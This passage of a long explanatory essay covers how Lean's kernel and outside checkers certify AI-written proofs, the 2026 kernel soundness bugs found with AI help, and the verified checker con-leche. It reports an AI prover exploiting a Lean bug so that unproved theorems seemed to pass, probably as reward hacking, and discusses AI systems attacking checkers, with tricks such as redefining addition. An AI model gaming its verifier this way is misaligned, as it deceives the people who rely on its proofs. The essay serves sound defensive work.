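| 50 | 82% | 74% | 61% |
| 100 | 80% | 80% | 37% |
| No end | 80% | 80% | 0% |

After 100 links, it hardly matters whether the last claim is true. Atkinson and Peijnenburg conclude that the effect of each further doubt fades away in Hume's regress, but the original belief does not.

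The relay of verdicts follows the same arithmetic, with 0.95 and 0.05 as the two chances, and the chance that the final verdict is correct approaches 50% as the relay gets longer. The proof loses influence on that verdict because it is at the far end of the chain. In Hume's regress the proof is at the near end, so the most remote doubts lose influence instead.

Doubts about a checker may reduce confidence in a proof only slightly, because a faulty checker can still accept correct proofs. For example, an accepted proof might have a 99% chance of being correct if the checker is sound and a 90% chance if it is faulty. If the same figures apply at every step of a chain in which each checker is checked by another, the chance that the original proof is correct approaches about 98.9% as the chain gets longer.

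Philosophers still disagree about Hume's argument. Millican (2018) says in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* that the argument has recently gained many defenders, who reject the standard objection that repeated reflection need not lower a probability. Some scholars don't think Hume was making a calculation. Atkinson and Peijnenburg cite David Owen, who thinks the argument is about beliefs losing their force in the mind. Owen notes that giving a claim zero probability would mean being certain that it is false, which is not scepticism.

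*A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* raises a different objection, that Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples don't show a belief being justified by an endless chain. Both this objection and the arithmetic can be right. We can calculate what follows from the chances of 0.99 and 0.04, but we still need a reason to believe those figures. For a proof checker, that reason would have to come from evidence, such as tests on proofs whose correctness is already known.

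Doubts about distant claims also lose their effect slowly when each claim depends almost entirely on the next. In a chain of three links with α at 0.9999 and β at 0.0001, *A* has a 99.97% chance of being true if the last claim is true and a 0.03% chance if it is false, so confidence in *A* depends almost entirely on whatever supports the last claim. Atkinson and Peijnenburg note that even an endless chain can fail to settle on a definite value if its links approach strict logical implication quickly enough.

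## How a formal checker works and what its approval certifies

A formal checker tests proofs against fixed rules that anyone can read. With an AI verifier, we may know how often it has been wrong about similar proofs, but we can't be sure why it accepted a particular one. The easiest way to see what a formal checker's acceptance means is to follow a very small theorem through Lean.

### From a statement to a proof term

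*Tactics*, a chapter of the textbook Theorem Proving in Lean 4, uses the theorem that if *p* is true and *q* is true, then "*p* and *q* and *p*" is true. In Lean, the statement looks like this:

`theorem test (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p`

The brackets introduce two propositions, *p* and *q*, and name the assumptions that they hold, so `hp` stands for a proof of *p* and `hq` for a proof of *q*. The claim comes after the last colon, and ∧ means "and". Next comes the proof script, a list of commands called tactics:

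```
apply And.intro
exact hp
apply And.intro
exact hq
exact hp
```

The first command splits the goal in two: prove *p*, and prove "*q* and *p*". The second uses the assumption `hp` to settle the first of these, and the other three deal with "*q* and *p*" in the same way. The script is only a set of instructions for finding a proof. When Lean runs it, the tactics build a proof term, an expression that contains the whole proof:

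`fun p q hp hq => ⟨hp, hq, hp⟩`

The angle brackets are short for `And.intro hp (And.intro hq hp)`. The logical rule `And.intro` takes a proof of *A* and a proof of *B* and returns a proof of "*A* and *B*". A shorter script with two commands produces the same term.

The kernel receives the statement and the term, but not the script. It works out what the term proves, starting from the inside. `And.intro hq hp` combines a proof of *q* with a proof of *p*, so it proves "*q* and *p*". Combining `hp` with this proof gives a proof of "*p* and *q* and *p*", which matches the statement, so the kernel accepts it. If a faulty tactic had produced `⟨hp, hp, hq⟩`, the kernel would have rejected it because it proves "*p* and *p* and *q*".

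The kernel checks a research-level proof in the same way, but the terms are far larger and refer to earlier theorems by name. It can also calculate while it compares two expressions, so it can confirm that 2 + 3 = 5 without a separate proof.

Other parts of Lean do the more complicated work before the kernel starts. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* explains that the elaborator, which translates what people write into the kernel's simpler language, must rewrite every recursive definition in a restricted form that always terminates. Without this restriction, a "proof" could cite itself and so prove any statement. The kernel doesn't check for such loops because its language can't express them.

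### Why the author's reliability doesn't matter

No general procedure can decide whether a statement has a proof, but a program can decide whether a given formal text is a proof of a given statement. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, call this second fact the basis of all proof-checking systems. The kernel examines only the resulting text, so it doesn't matter whether the proof was found by luck, insight or a huge search.

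The tactics don't need to be reliable either. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online book by ammkrn, gives the example of Aesop, a popular tool that searches for Lean proofs. Its code contains a definition that breaks the kernel's rules, so its developers had to mark it "unsafe" before Lean would allow it. People can still rely on the proofs Aesop finds, because the kernel checks each one as an ordinary term. The same is true of Lean proofs written by an AI system, however it was trained.

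### Two ways to keep the trusted part small

This arrangement helps only if the checker is easier to trust than the proofs, which hasn't always been the case. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) reports J Moore's remark that, for a long time, the code of the early proof assistant NQTHM was longer than all the proofs it had checked, so a sceptic would have done better to read the proofs.

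The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn emphasised that a checker can be small even when the proof is enormous, because it only has to test whether each step follows one of a few rules. Barendregt and Wiedijk say that a proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if a small independent program can check its proofs. Lean meets it because it keeps the proof terms. A sceptic can write a new checker and then has to trust only that program, the hardware and software it runs on, and the rules of the logic. According to ammkrn, writing one takes more than an afternoon, but a capable amateur could do it.

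The British computer scientist Robin Milner developed the other classic design in the 1970s to save memory. His first proof assistant, Stanford LCF, ran on a machine that could address little more than one megabyte, and stored proofs soon filled it. As Paulson explains in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022), the next version, Edinburgh LCF, kept the theorems and discarded the proofs. To make this safe, Milner made "theorem" a protected data type, so that only the axioms and rules of the logic can create a theorem. Users can write any program they like to search for a proof, but the programming language prevents that program from producing a theorem in any other way. The proof assistant Isabelle still works like this.

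Users of an LCF system have to trust the protected operations and the programming language that protects them. The system produces no separate certificate, so anyone who doubts a proof has to run the script again in the same system. With a de Bruijn system, they can choose their own checker, but the proofs that have to be stored are very large. A de Bruijn system seems better for proofs from an untrusted AI system, since the recipient can check the finished term without running any of the author's code. The two designs can also work together, and Pollack suggests using Milner's method to write the small independent checker.

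Paulson thinks that neither design is enough, because both ignore the proof script that a person might read. A readable proof can convince someone who distrusts computers. It can also expose a wrong definition, because the steps will then depart from the expected reasoning. Asking for readable proofs makes sense when people write them, but hardly anyone will read the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, however clear they are.

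### Checks for a proof from an untrusted source

Lean users normally look for the double check mark that appears beside a theorem when the kernel has accepted it. The Lean Language Reference recommends a series of further checks when a proof's author might be careless or dishonest.

The first concerns missing steps. Lean lets people write `sorry` in place of a proof they haven't finished, and the check mark still appears if the gap is in an earlier result that the theorem uses. A command called `#print axioms` exposes such gaps by listing everything that the theorem assumes without proof. An honest list contains at most three standard axioms:

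- `propext`, which says that two statements are equal if each implies the other
- `Classical.choice`, a form of the axiom of choice
- `Quot.sound`, which lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal

A gap in the proof appears as a fourth entry, `sorryAx`. Any axiom that the author added also appears, including one that assumes the theorem itself. An entry with `_native` in its name means that Lean ran compiled code for a calculation and accepted the result without checking it. External checkers can't confirm such a step because they don't have Lean's compiler, so a proof that needs the strictest checking can't use one.

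The second check is replay, in which a tool called lean4checker reads the compiled files where Lean saves its results and sends every stored proof through the kernel again. This matters because a program written in Lean can tamper with Lean's internal records to add a theorem that the kernel never examined. Replay also catches accidental faults in how Lean tracks results, for example when it processes several proofs at once.

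Replay can only check what is in the file. In 2025, an AI prover from DeepSeek exploited a Lean bug that let an ordinary tactic keep a theorem from reaching the kernel. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, points out that lean4checker alone would not have caught this, because it doesn't check that the theorem is there. Another contributor to the same discussion thought the model had probably learned to repeat the trick, since its training rewarded it for every theorem that seemed to pass.

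Rute also gives a two-line example that defeats all of these checks. The first line redefines addition of natural numbers as multiplication, and the second proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, since 1 × 0 is 0. The axiom list contains nothing suspect, replay succeeds, and Lean displays the theorem as "1 + 0 = 0". In *Checking large AI generated projects* (2025), Rute described building the project, listing the axioms and running lean4checker as the commonly recommended way to verify a large AI-written proof. A model trained to get past those checks could find the addition trick or a similar one.

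Building the project is also dangerous, because a Lean file can run any program on the computer that processes it. A malicious file could alter the Lean installation so that it accepts anything from then on. An attacker might also use the compiled files, since lean4checker loads them straight into memory without checking their format.

The tool that the manual recommends for untrusted proofs, comparator, deals with these problems together. Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, describes how it works. The user first writes a trusted "challenge" file that states the theorem and has `sorry` in place of the proof. The other party supplies a "solution" file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator then takes these steps:

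1. It builds each file in a sandbox, a restricted environment where the code can read the computer's files but can write to almost none of them.
2. It exports the results to a plain data format. The exported file contains definitions and proof terms but no code that could run.
3. It compares the theorem in the solution with the one in the challenge, including every definition that the statement depends on.
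4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It replays the exported proof through the kernel. The strictest setting uses all five kernels that come with Lean.

Rute's example fails at the third step because the two files define addition differently. A proof that leaves out the theorem also fails there. The user must not build the solution outside the sandbox before the check, because the solution's code could then rewrite the challenge.

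Comparator gives a weaker guarantee if the solution has to supply a definition as well as a proof. Suppose a challenge has a blank for whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and requires a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to whatever fills the blank. The intended answers are "true" and "false", but a solution can fill the blank with the hypothesis itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator will accept this, so the documentation requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever a challenge contains such blanks.

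### How this differs from an AI verifier's verdict

A formal checker's acceptance certifies only that the exact formal statement follows from the given definitions and axioms by the rules of the logic. But acceptance is a different kind of evidence for that claim than a language model's approval, even if the model is very rarely wrong.

The author has to supply every step of the proof, and the kernel has to check each one. An invalid symmetry argument got past every AI verifier in Moshkov and colleagues' test. It would have failed in Lean because the author would have needed a term that proves the symmetry claim, and no such term exists for a false claim. An appeal to "standard arguments" also fails unless the author can turn it into a term.

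The check is also deterministic. If a formal checker has no faults and its logic is consistent, its false acceptance rate is zero, and an accepted proof is correct even if it was the millionth attempt. Real checkers have had soundness bugs, so we can't assume a rate of exactly zero. The uncertainty is then whether the program contains a fault that this proof triggers, which people can investigate by reading the program or running a different checker.

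A rejection means much less than an approval, since it may show only that the author left out a step that any mathematician could fill in. A specially constructed input can also make Lean's checker run forever without reaching a verdict. The Lean developers know of no case where this happened by accident, but a user would find it hard to tell an endless check from a very slow one.

Finally, anyone can repeat the check. Lean's *Checker "official"*, a page of public test results, shows the official kernel checking all of Mathlib in about 34 minutes with 9.9 gigabytes of memory, so an ordinary laptop could run it. This repeatability answers an objection from 1979, when De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a proof gradually, through a social process of reading and discussion, whereas people can only accept a machine-checked proof on blind faith or not at all.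 Pollack agrees about the social process but replies that independent checking extends it to formal proofs. Each person who runs a different checker, or reads a checker's code, adds to the grounds for belief.

### What remains in the trusted base

Even the strictest check assumes that several things work correctly. The table combines the assumptions in The Lean Language Reference with those ammkrn lists.

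| What has to be right | How it could fail | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's logic | The rules and axioms contradict each other | Study of the rules by logicians; extra kernels don't help |
| The kernels | All of them share a fault that the proof triggers | More kernels, written separately |
| Software under the kernels | A compiler or a library for large numbers gives wrong results | Kernels written in different programming languages |
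| Comparator | It compares statements or axioms wrongly | Inspecting its code, or repeating the comparison with another tool |
| The sandbox | Malicious code escapes and changes the checker | Building the proof on a separate computer |
| Operating system and hardware | A fault corrupts the result | Repeating the check on a different system |
| The challenge file and everything it imports | The formal statement isn't the intended one | Careful reading by people who know the subject |

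Large-number arithmetic is on the list because Lean's kernel uses a fast library for calculations with big numbers instead of working them out from the rules. Barendregt and Wiedijk acknowledge that calculation inside a checker makes the de Bruijn criterion somewhat harder to meet, since it makes the checker less simple. They consider such calculation justified because the basic steps of any computation are simple too.

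Pollack considers it unlikely that a fault in the computer or operating system would make a checker accept a bad proof, and "incredible" that independent systems would make the same mistake. He worries more about bugs in the checking program, which would be present on every machine that runs it.

No program can determine whether the challenge file matches what its author meant, so a person has to read it, but the amount of reading is manageable. Pollack notes that the reader has to understand the statement, the definitions it depends on and any added assumptions, but can skip the lemmas and definitions that appear only inside the proof.

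## Errors found in formal checkers in 2026, and what second checkers caught

In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin reported that Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, had searched for faults in proof checkers. The model found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. It found none in Lean's official kernel and two in nanoda, the main outside checker for Lean. Anything follows from a falsehood, so a checker that accepts such a proof will accept a proof of any statement.

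The result was awkward for people who used nanoda as a backup. The case for outside checkers is that a developer's own tests tend to miss soundness bugs. *Lean4Lean* (2024), a paper about another outside checker, notes that testing works better on common, minor faults, whereas soundness bugs are rare and usually occur where the developer never thought something could go wrong. Someone who writes a checker from scratch may think of different cases. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in Rust, while the official kernel is in C++. In early 2024, Bailey announced a version for the current Lean and a draft book on writing such checkers, in a post kept in the Zulip Chat Archive.

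The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs Lean checkers on the same valid and invalid proofs, has tests for two faults that used to let nanoda accept proofs of falsehood. In the first, covered by *Test "level-imax-leq"*, nanoda ignored an amount added to one level when comparing two of the numbered levels into which Lean sorts types to prevent paradoxes. In the second, covered by *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, nanoda should have worked out the rules for calculating with a data type and compared them with the rules in the file, but it compared the file's rules with themselves, so any rules passed.

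The official kernel rejects both of these proofs. If a proof has to pass both checkers, a fault in nanoda alone can't let a wrong proof through. The fault would matter only if the official kernel also failed on the same proof, as happened in July.

### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The "disproof" contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it.

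The disproof relied on two unrelated bugs, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. The official kernel's bug concerned inductive types, which are data types defined by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. An inductive type is nested if its members can contain, say, lists of other members, as a tree contains a list of smaller trees. The kernel replaces the nested part with an auxiliary type that it generates, and then checks that type. If the nested part had an argument that none of the data used, the replacement dropped the argument and the kernel never checked it.

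Nanoda did check the argument. But an expression that extracts a component from a structure has to name the structure's type, and the older nanoda didn't verify that name. The disproof used such an expression, which the older nanoda wrongly accepted, in the position that the official kernel didn't check.

On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of falsehood and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it had been fixed about a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that the timing might instead be explained by the recent release of models strong enough to find the kernel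 bug.

The checker lean4lean would not have caught the bug. Mario Carneiro wrote it in Lean, and its handling of inductive types was translated from the official kernel, so it had the same bug. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean is "not really an independent implementation". Carneiro also aims to prove lean4lean correct, and de Moura expects this work would have exposed the bug, but the proof had not yet covered inductive types.

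Ordinary use of Lean could not trigger the kernel bug, because the part of Lean that processes what people write catches the bad argument first. An attacker needs a program that sends the definition straight to the kernel, so some people proposed restricting such programs. De Moura calls this misguided, since an attacker could also write the compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, and the kernel has to reject a bad definition wherever it comes from.

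Comparator, the strict procedure that Lean's manual recommends for untrusted proofs, also missed the bug if it ran only the official kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release notes for the fix, reports this and urges anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda too. The public comparator website now runs nanoda by default, and its maintainers check for new versions daily.

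### The bug hunt

The Collatz bug was the second soundness bug in Lean's kernel that week. Patrick Hulin had found the first with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When Lean stores an ordinary definition or a theorem, the kernel checks that every variable in it has been introduced. VulnCheck's security advisory, *Lean 4 before 4.32.2 Kernel Accepts Opaque Declaration*, explains that the kernel skipped this check for "opaque" definitions, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. The advisory rates the fault as medium severity. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit Hulin's bug. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, and comparator was unaffected.

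After the Collatz report, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to help Lean's developers look for more faults. De Moura reported on August 1 that the search had led to six repairs and that nanoda caught all of the faults. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classifies three of the six as definite soundness bugs, one as a possible soundness bug, and two as not known to be soundness bugs. Comparator's own precautions blocked five of the six even when it ran the official kernel alone, so nanoda was needed for only one.

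The bug that got past comparator involved Lean's rule against extracting data from proofs. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so if one carried "true" and another "false", extracting those values would make true equal to false. A checker must therefore establish that a source isn't a proof before it allows an expression to extract data from it. The official kernel checked for the label that marks propositions but missed labels that needed simplifying first.

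Selsam then used OpenAI's internal models to find three more ways to prove a falsehood. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes the fixes, released on August 21. One fault was in the same protective rule. When a calculation got stuck before showing whether something was a proposition, the kernel treated it as not being one instead of rejecting the expression. Nanoda also accepted the bad proof that used this fault. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean doesn't have it.

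Another fault came from reusing earlier results. The kernel's equality test is incomplete, so it may find that *A* equals *B* and that *B* equals *C* but fail to find that *A* equals *C*. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had already found equal, so its result for *A* and *C* could depend on what it had compared before. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* uses this to get different results at two stages of one job, so the kernel generates a data type's rule incorrectly, and the rule doesn't match its own description. Rechecking the exported proof with the official kernel didn't help, because it generated the same faulty rule again. Checkers that build the rule in their own way rejected the proof.

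The last fault was in the software underneath the kernel. Lean counts the references to each object in memory, and an attacker could make that counter overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The overflow corrupted the memory, and an attacker could use the corruption to produce a proof of falsehood. Pollack thought in 1997 that faults beneath a checker were unlikely to make it accept a bad proof. That may still be true of accidents, but it is no longer safe to assume when the proof comes from someone looking for such faults.

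The table covers the soundness bugs described in de Moura's postmortem, the release notes and the Arena's tests.

| Missing or faulty check | Who found it, and with what | Accepted the bad proof | Refused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing for an added amount when comparing type levels | Not named | nanoda | Official kernel |
| Comparing a data type's rules with independently derived ones | Not named | nanoda | Official kernel |
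| Stray variables in opaque definitions | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Official kernel | Comparator |
| Unused arguments in nested types (the Collatz case) | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Official kernel, lean4lean, and an older nanoda because of a separate bug | Up-to-date nanoda |
| Recognizing a proposition whose label needs simplifying | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's cybersecurity AI | Official kernel | nanoda |
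| Clashes with names that the kernel generates for nested types | The same | Official kernel | nanoda, comparator |
| A fault in Lean's system for dividing code into modules | The same | Official kernel | nanoda, comparator |
| Consistent answers about which expressions are equal | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Official kernel | nanoda |
| Rejecting an expression when it is unclear whether it is a proposition | The same | Official kernel, nanoda | lean4lean (believed) |
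| Overflow of a memory counter under the kernel | The same | Official kernel | nanoda and others that don't use Lean's runtime |

Four of these faults were in the official kernel's code and could let a bad proof through even after comparator had exported and replayed it. They are the Collatz bug, the two faults in recognizing propositions and the inconsistent equality test. An up-to-date nanoda rejected three of the four bad proofs, and lean4lean probably rejects the fourth. Four cases are too few to give an error rate, particularly since people found them by searching the official kernel and then tried the results on nanoda.

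The July and August errors also show how hard it is to pick the right second checker in advance. In July, nanoda looked like the better choice because Bailey had written it separately, while lean4lean failed along with the official kernel it copied. In August, nanoda shared the official kernel's fault despite being written separately. Whether an expression is a proposition is usually obvious, so two programmers could easily both overlook the rare case in which the calculation gets stuck.

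### Paulson's objection

Lawrence Paulson, who helped to develop Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the Collatz case. In a July 30 post on Machine Logic, he wrote that he knows of no instance in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that had already passed a proof assistant's kernel. Outside checkers need stored proofs, which take up a lot of memory. Paulson compares relying on such checkers to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't start either.

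In a postmortem published two days later, de Moura interpreted the same events the opposite way. Fooling both programs took two distinct bugs, so he thinks checking with an independent kernel still works, as long as users keep both programs up to date.

Taken literally, Paulson's statement was soon out of date. By the end of August, two kinds of bad proof had passed the official kernel and comparator's other precautions but not nanoda. However, people had built these proofs to demonstrate bugs. Paulson may have meant a proof offered in good faith that only a second checker showed to be wrong, and Lean's 2026 record contains no such case. The closest is a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, but the second checker accepted it.

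The objection that a second check takes too much computing time is weaker than it used to be. The Lean Kernel Arena stores Mathlib for its tests in a 5.9-gigabyte file. The official kernel checks this file in 34 minutes of processor time, Nanoda in about 16, and the fastest checker in about one.

Paulson's other argument has held up better. Isabelle and similar systems derive data types and recursive functions from a few simple principles, which is laborious but keeps this machinery out of the kernel. Lean and Rocq build much of it into the kernel, where a mistake can make the whole system unsound. Paulson says that several of Rocq's soundness bugs came from this design. He expects fewer bugs in HOL Light and HOL4, whose kernels are very small, and admits that Isabelle has had more than those two. The table supports his argument, since six of its ten faults concern inductive types or the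 extraction of data from them.

Breitner thinks that people have exaggerated the danger in Lean's theory of nested types, and blames the program's complicated bookkeeping instead. That is compatible with Paulson's point, since a simpler kernel would have less bookkeeping to get wrong. On August 17, Breitner announced lean-inductive-models, a tool that does something close to what Paulson recommends. It takes a Lean proof, rebuilds its inductive types from five basic ones, and proves that the calculation rules hold. It caught both of the bad proofs that an OpenAI agent had built from the inconsistent equality test. The tool can add some of the rigour that Paulson finds missing from the kernel only because Lean stores its proofs in a form that other programs can read.

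Lean's developers have also made the official kernel check more of its own work. It used to generate the rules for an inductive type and install them without checking them. It now checks that each rule matches its description, which would have exposed the faulty rule in the equality case. The kernel also now limits the size of the numbers it will calculate with. It requires a newer version of the library that handles large numbers, because older versions could give wrong results in rare cases.

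### Accidents and deliberate search

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate deliberately constructed proofs from honest mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) states that all three of Selsam's August faults require deliberately constructed input. They matter for proofs from untrusted sources, but not for a mathematician who writes and checks a proof in the ordinary way. An honest but mistaken proof is very unlikely to trigger even one such fault. If each of two checkers had a fault that independently let through one mistaken proof in 100,000, only one in 10 billion would get past both.

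Extra checkers help against someone searching for a flawed proof that every checker will accept, but much less than they help against accidents. The rarity of inputs that trigger a fault doesn't protect against a search, because the attacker needs to find only one. The attacker can succeed if each checker has a usable fault that the attacker knows about and a single proof can exploit all of them. Suppose that each of two checkers independently has a 10% chance of having such a fault, and that the faults can always be combined. Then the attacker has a 1% chance of being able to fool both, and adding a third such checker reduces this to 0.1%.

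The Collatz disproof shows why combining faults can be easy. Because there was a place the official kernel didn't check, an attacker could put anything there, including whatever would fool the other checker. Publicly reporting a fixed bug also creates a risk, because the report shows attackers how to exploit copies that haven't been updated. The AI model may or may not have come to use the nanoda bug this way, but an attacker could deliberately use such a report.

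An AI system told to prove a theorem might also search for bugs in the checker on its own initiative, if exploiting one is easier than finding the proof. Breitner, writing on December 3, considers this worry theoretical so far. Breitner has seen "publicity stunts" in which someone made an agent look sneaky, but no AI agent that tried to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked to.

At least one case fits this view poorly. DeepSeek's prover exploited the Lean bug that Rute described, and as far as anyone has reported, nobody had asked it to. The bug was outside the kernel, so the case doesn't show an AI system defeating a kernel on its own initiative. But if training had rewarded the trick, the model could produce the same result as a deliberate attack without intending to cheat.

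Breitner's observation is still useful evidence. By December AI systems had written a great many Lean proofs, and Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, had not come across an unprompted attack on them. But we can't infer from this how future models will behave, or how often a successful attack would go unnoticed. Running several current checkers takes so little effort that it makes sense to guard against an attack when a proof matters.

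### Thirty-six checkers

On February 25, 2026, Breitner counted five separate Lean proof checkers in the Arena, in a post in the Zulip Chat Archive. By December there were 36, including one written in COBOL and one in TeX, a typesetting language. The Arena ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject and how fast they are.

In late November, 27 of the 36 checkers accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs, though some of them declined to check a few. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean were among the 27. The other nine accepted between one and six each, and six of those nine accepted the same invalid proof about a nested type. Two pairs among the six appear from their names to be versions of the same program, so perhaps only four of these failures were independent, but four is still far more than chance would produce.

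Using more checkers also means more disagreement about proofs that may be harmless. One example from the follow-up to the Collatz bug is the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"*, in which a nested type has an argument that is valid but isn't the expected one. Nobody has derived a falsehood from it, and whether a checker should accept it is unsettled. Seventeen checkers accept it, including nanoda, seventeen reject it, including the official kernel, and two decline to answer. The Arena has 30 such corner cases, which it leaves out of the scores. They seldom come up in practice, but if every checker had to accept a proof, any proof that depended on one of these cases would be rejected.

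A perfect score is also less reassuring than it looks, because many of the tests record faults that people have already found. For instance, Anthony Wang used the AI system Aristotle to find the false proof behind the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "large-elim-param"*. Once a test like this is public, developers can make sure their checkers pass it.

In the February post, Breitner reported that the official kernel, lean4lean and nanoda had each passed every test in the Arena, although not all at the same time. Stérin's search in March also found no faults in the official kernel. The Arena later ran an old version of that kernel, 4.28.0, on the tests added after July. The old version accepted the invalid proofs for the Collatz bug, for both faults in recognizing propositions and for the inconsistent equality test, so these faults were very probably already present in February and March.

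## Formal checkers that are themselves proved correct

Each test in the Lean Kernel Arena covers one input, and people write tests for the cases they think of. A proof about a checker can cover every input, and by October Lean had a checker with such a proof.

### What a soundness proof establishes

De Moura describes the central theorem about the checker con-leche, which states that every environment it accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is the full collection of definitions, axioms and theorems in a file. A model gives each of them a meaning in terms of sets. A type becomes a set, and anything of that type becomes a member of the set. A true proposition becomes a set with one member, a false proposition the empty set, and a proof a member of the set for the proposition it proves.

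If con-leche accepted a proof of falsehood, the model would have to map that proof to a member of the empty set. The empty set has no members, so con-leche never accepts such a proof. It must also reject any file that assumes a falsehood as an axiom, since no model could satisfy that axiom.

Proving a checker sound means covering the rare cases too. Anyone trying to prove the official kernel sound would have needed a model for every nested type it accepts, and would have got stuck on the unchecked argument behind the Collatz "disproof".

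The theorem rules out only false acceptances. A program that rejected every file would satisfy it, so con-leche has to be run to show that it is useful. In late November, con-leche accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs in the Lean Kernel Arena and rejected none of the 150 valid ones, but it gave no verdict on nine of the 247, including one large project. It checked Mathlib in 17 minutes of processor time, about half as long as the official kernel took.

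### Why the proof has to assume something

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, shows that a consistent theory can't prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. An inconsistent theory can prove anything, including its own consistency, so such a proof wouldn't be evidence of consistency. If con-leche accepts everything that Lean's logic can prove, an unconditional proof in Lean that con-leche is consistent would also prove Lean consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The proof therefore assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent.

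That set theory has to be stronger than ZFC, the standard foundation of mathematics. Lean sorts types into an endless series of levels, and modelling them requires strongly inaccessible cardinals, which are sets too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is. Set theorists have studied these cardinals for about a century without finding a contradiction, but ZFC can't prove that they exist.

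Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that any statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. This is a closer match than being equally safe from contradiction, since two equally safe theories can still prove different theorems. For these statements, someone who accepts the set theory has no further reason to doubt Lean's rules.

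Lean can prove weaker theories consistent. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) proves the consistency of ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. The proof uses none of Lean's three standard axioms, only two of Lean's levels and the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false. Researchers had expected such a small part of Lean to be much weaker than ZF.

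### Earlier verified checkers

Researchers working on other proof assistants had already found ways to work within Gödel's limit. In 2006 John Harrison used HOL Light to prove that its own logic, without the axiom of infinity, is consistent. He also proved that the full logic is consistent, but this required an extra axiom supplying a larger universe of sets. His proofs did not cover the rules for introducing new definitions.

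The MetaCoq project worked on Coq, now called Rocq, whose logic is much closer to Lean's. In 2020 Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues presented a checker for the core of Coq and proved in Coq that it follows the rules of the logic. They had to assume that every calculation in that logic terminates, which implies that the logic is consistent. Following the rules is a different property from the one proved for con-leche, because a checker could correctly follow rules that are contradictory.

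Candle, published in 2022, is a version of HOL Light built on CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has been proved correct. Candle's soundness theorem therefore extends to the machine code that the processor runs. Con-leche's theorem does not extend that far, though it covers a more complex logic.

### How con-leche came about

When the kernel bugs appeared in July 2026, the obvious plan was to wait for Carneiro to finish verifying lean4lean, but Breitner looked for something quicker and began with a "verifying" checker. Such a checker justifies each step of each run in a simpler logic, whereas a verified checker comes with one proof that covers all its future runs.

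On July 30 Breitner asked Claude to build one from nanoda's code. The checker would contain a small proof system for set theory, designed like Milner's LCF. Whenever the checker simplified one expression to another, it would also prove that both stood for the same set. Whenever it worked out an expression's type, it would prove that the expression's set was a member of the type's set.

After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow to be practical, partly because it had to construct so many set-theoretic statements. Applying a function to an argument, which a checker does constantly, added more work. Before replacing the application with its result, the program had to establish that the function's set really was a function and that the argument lay in its domain. In ordinary type theory, both facts follow from the typing rules. Here, they didn't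 follow from the whole expression belonging to some set, so the program had to work out both types again before every such step. Breitner called this extra work a "certification tax" and abandoned the project. One piece survived as lean-inductive-models, the tool that rebuilds data types from five basic ones.

Con-leche is a verified checker. Claude wrote the program and its consistency proof in Lean, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner, and the official Lean kernel checked the proof. De Moura announced on October 15 that Lean would ship with con-leche. A month later it was among the checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

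### A Rust translation and a second proof

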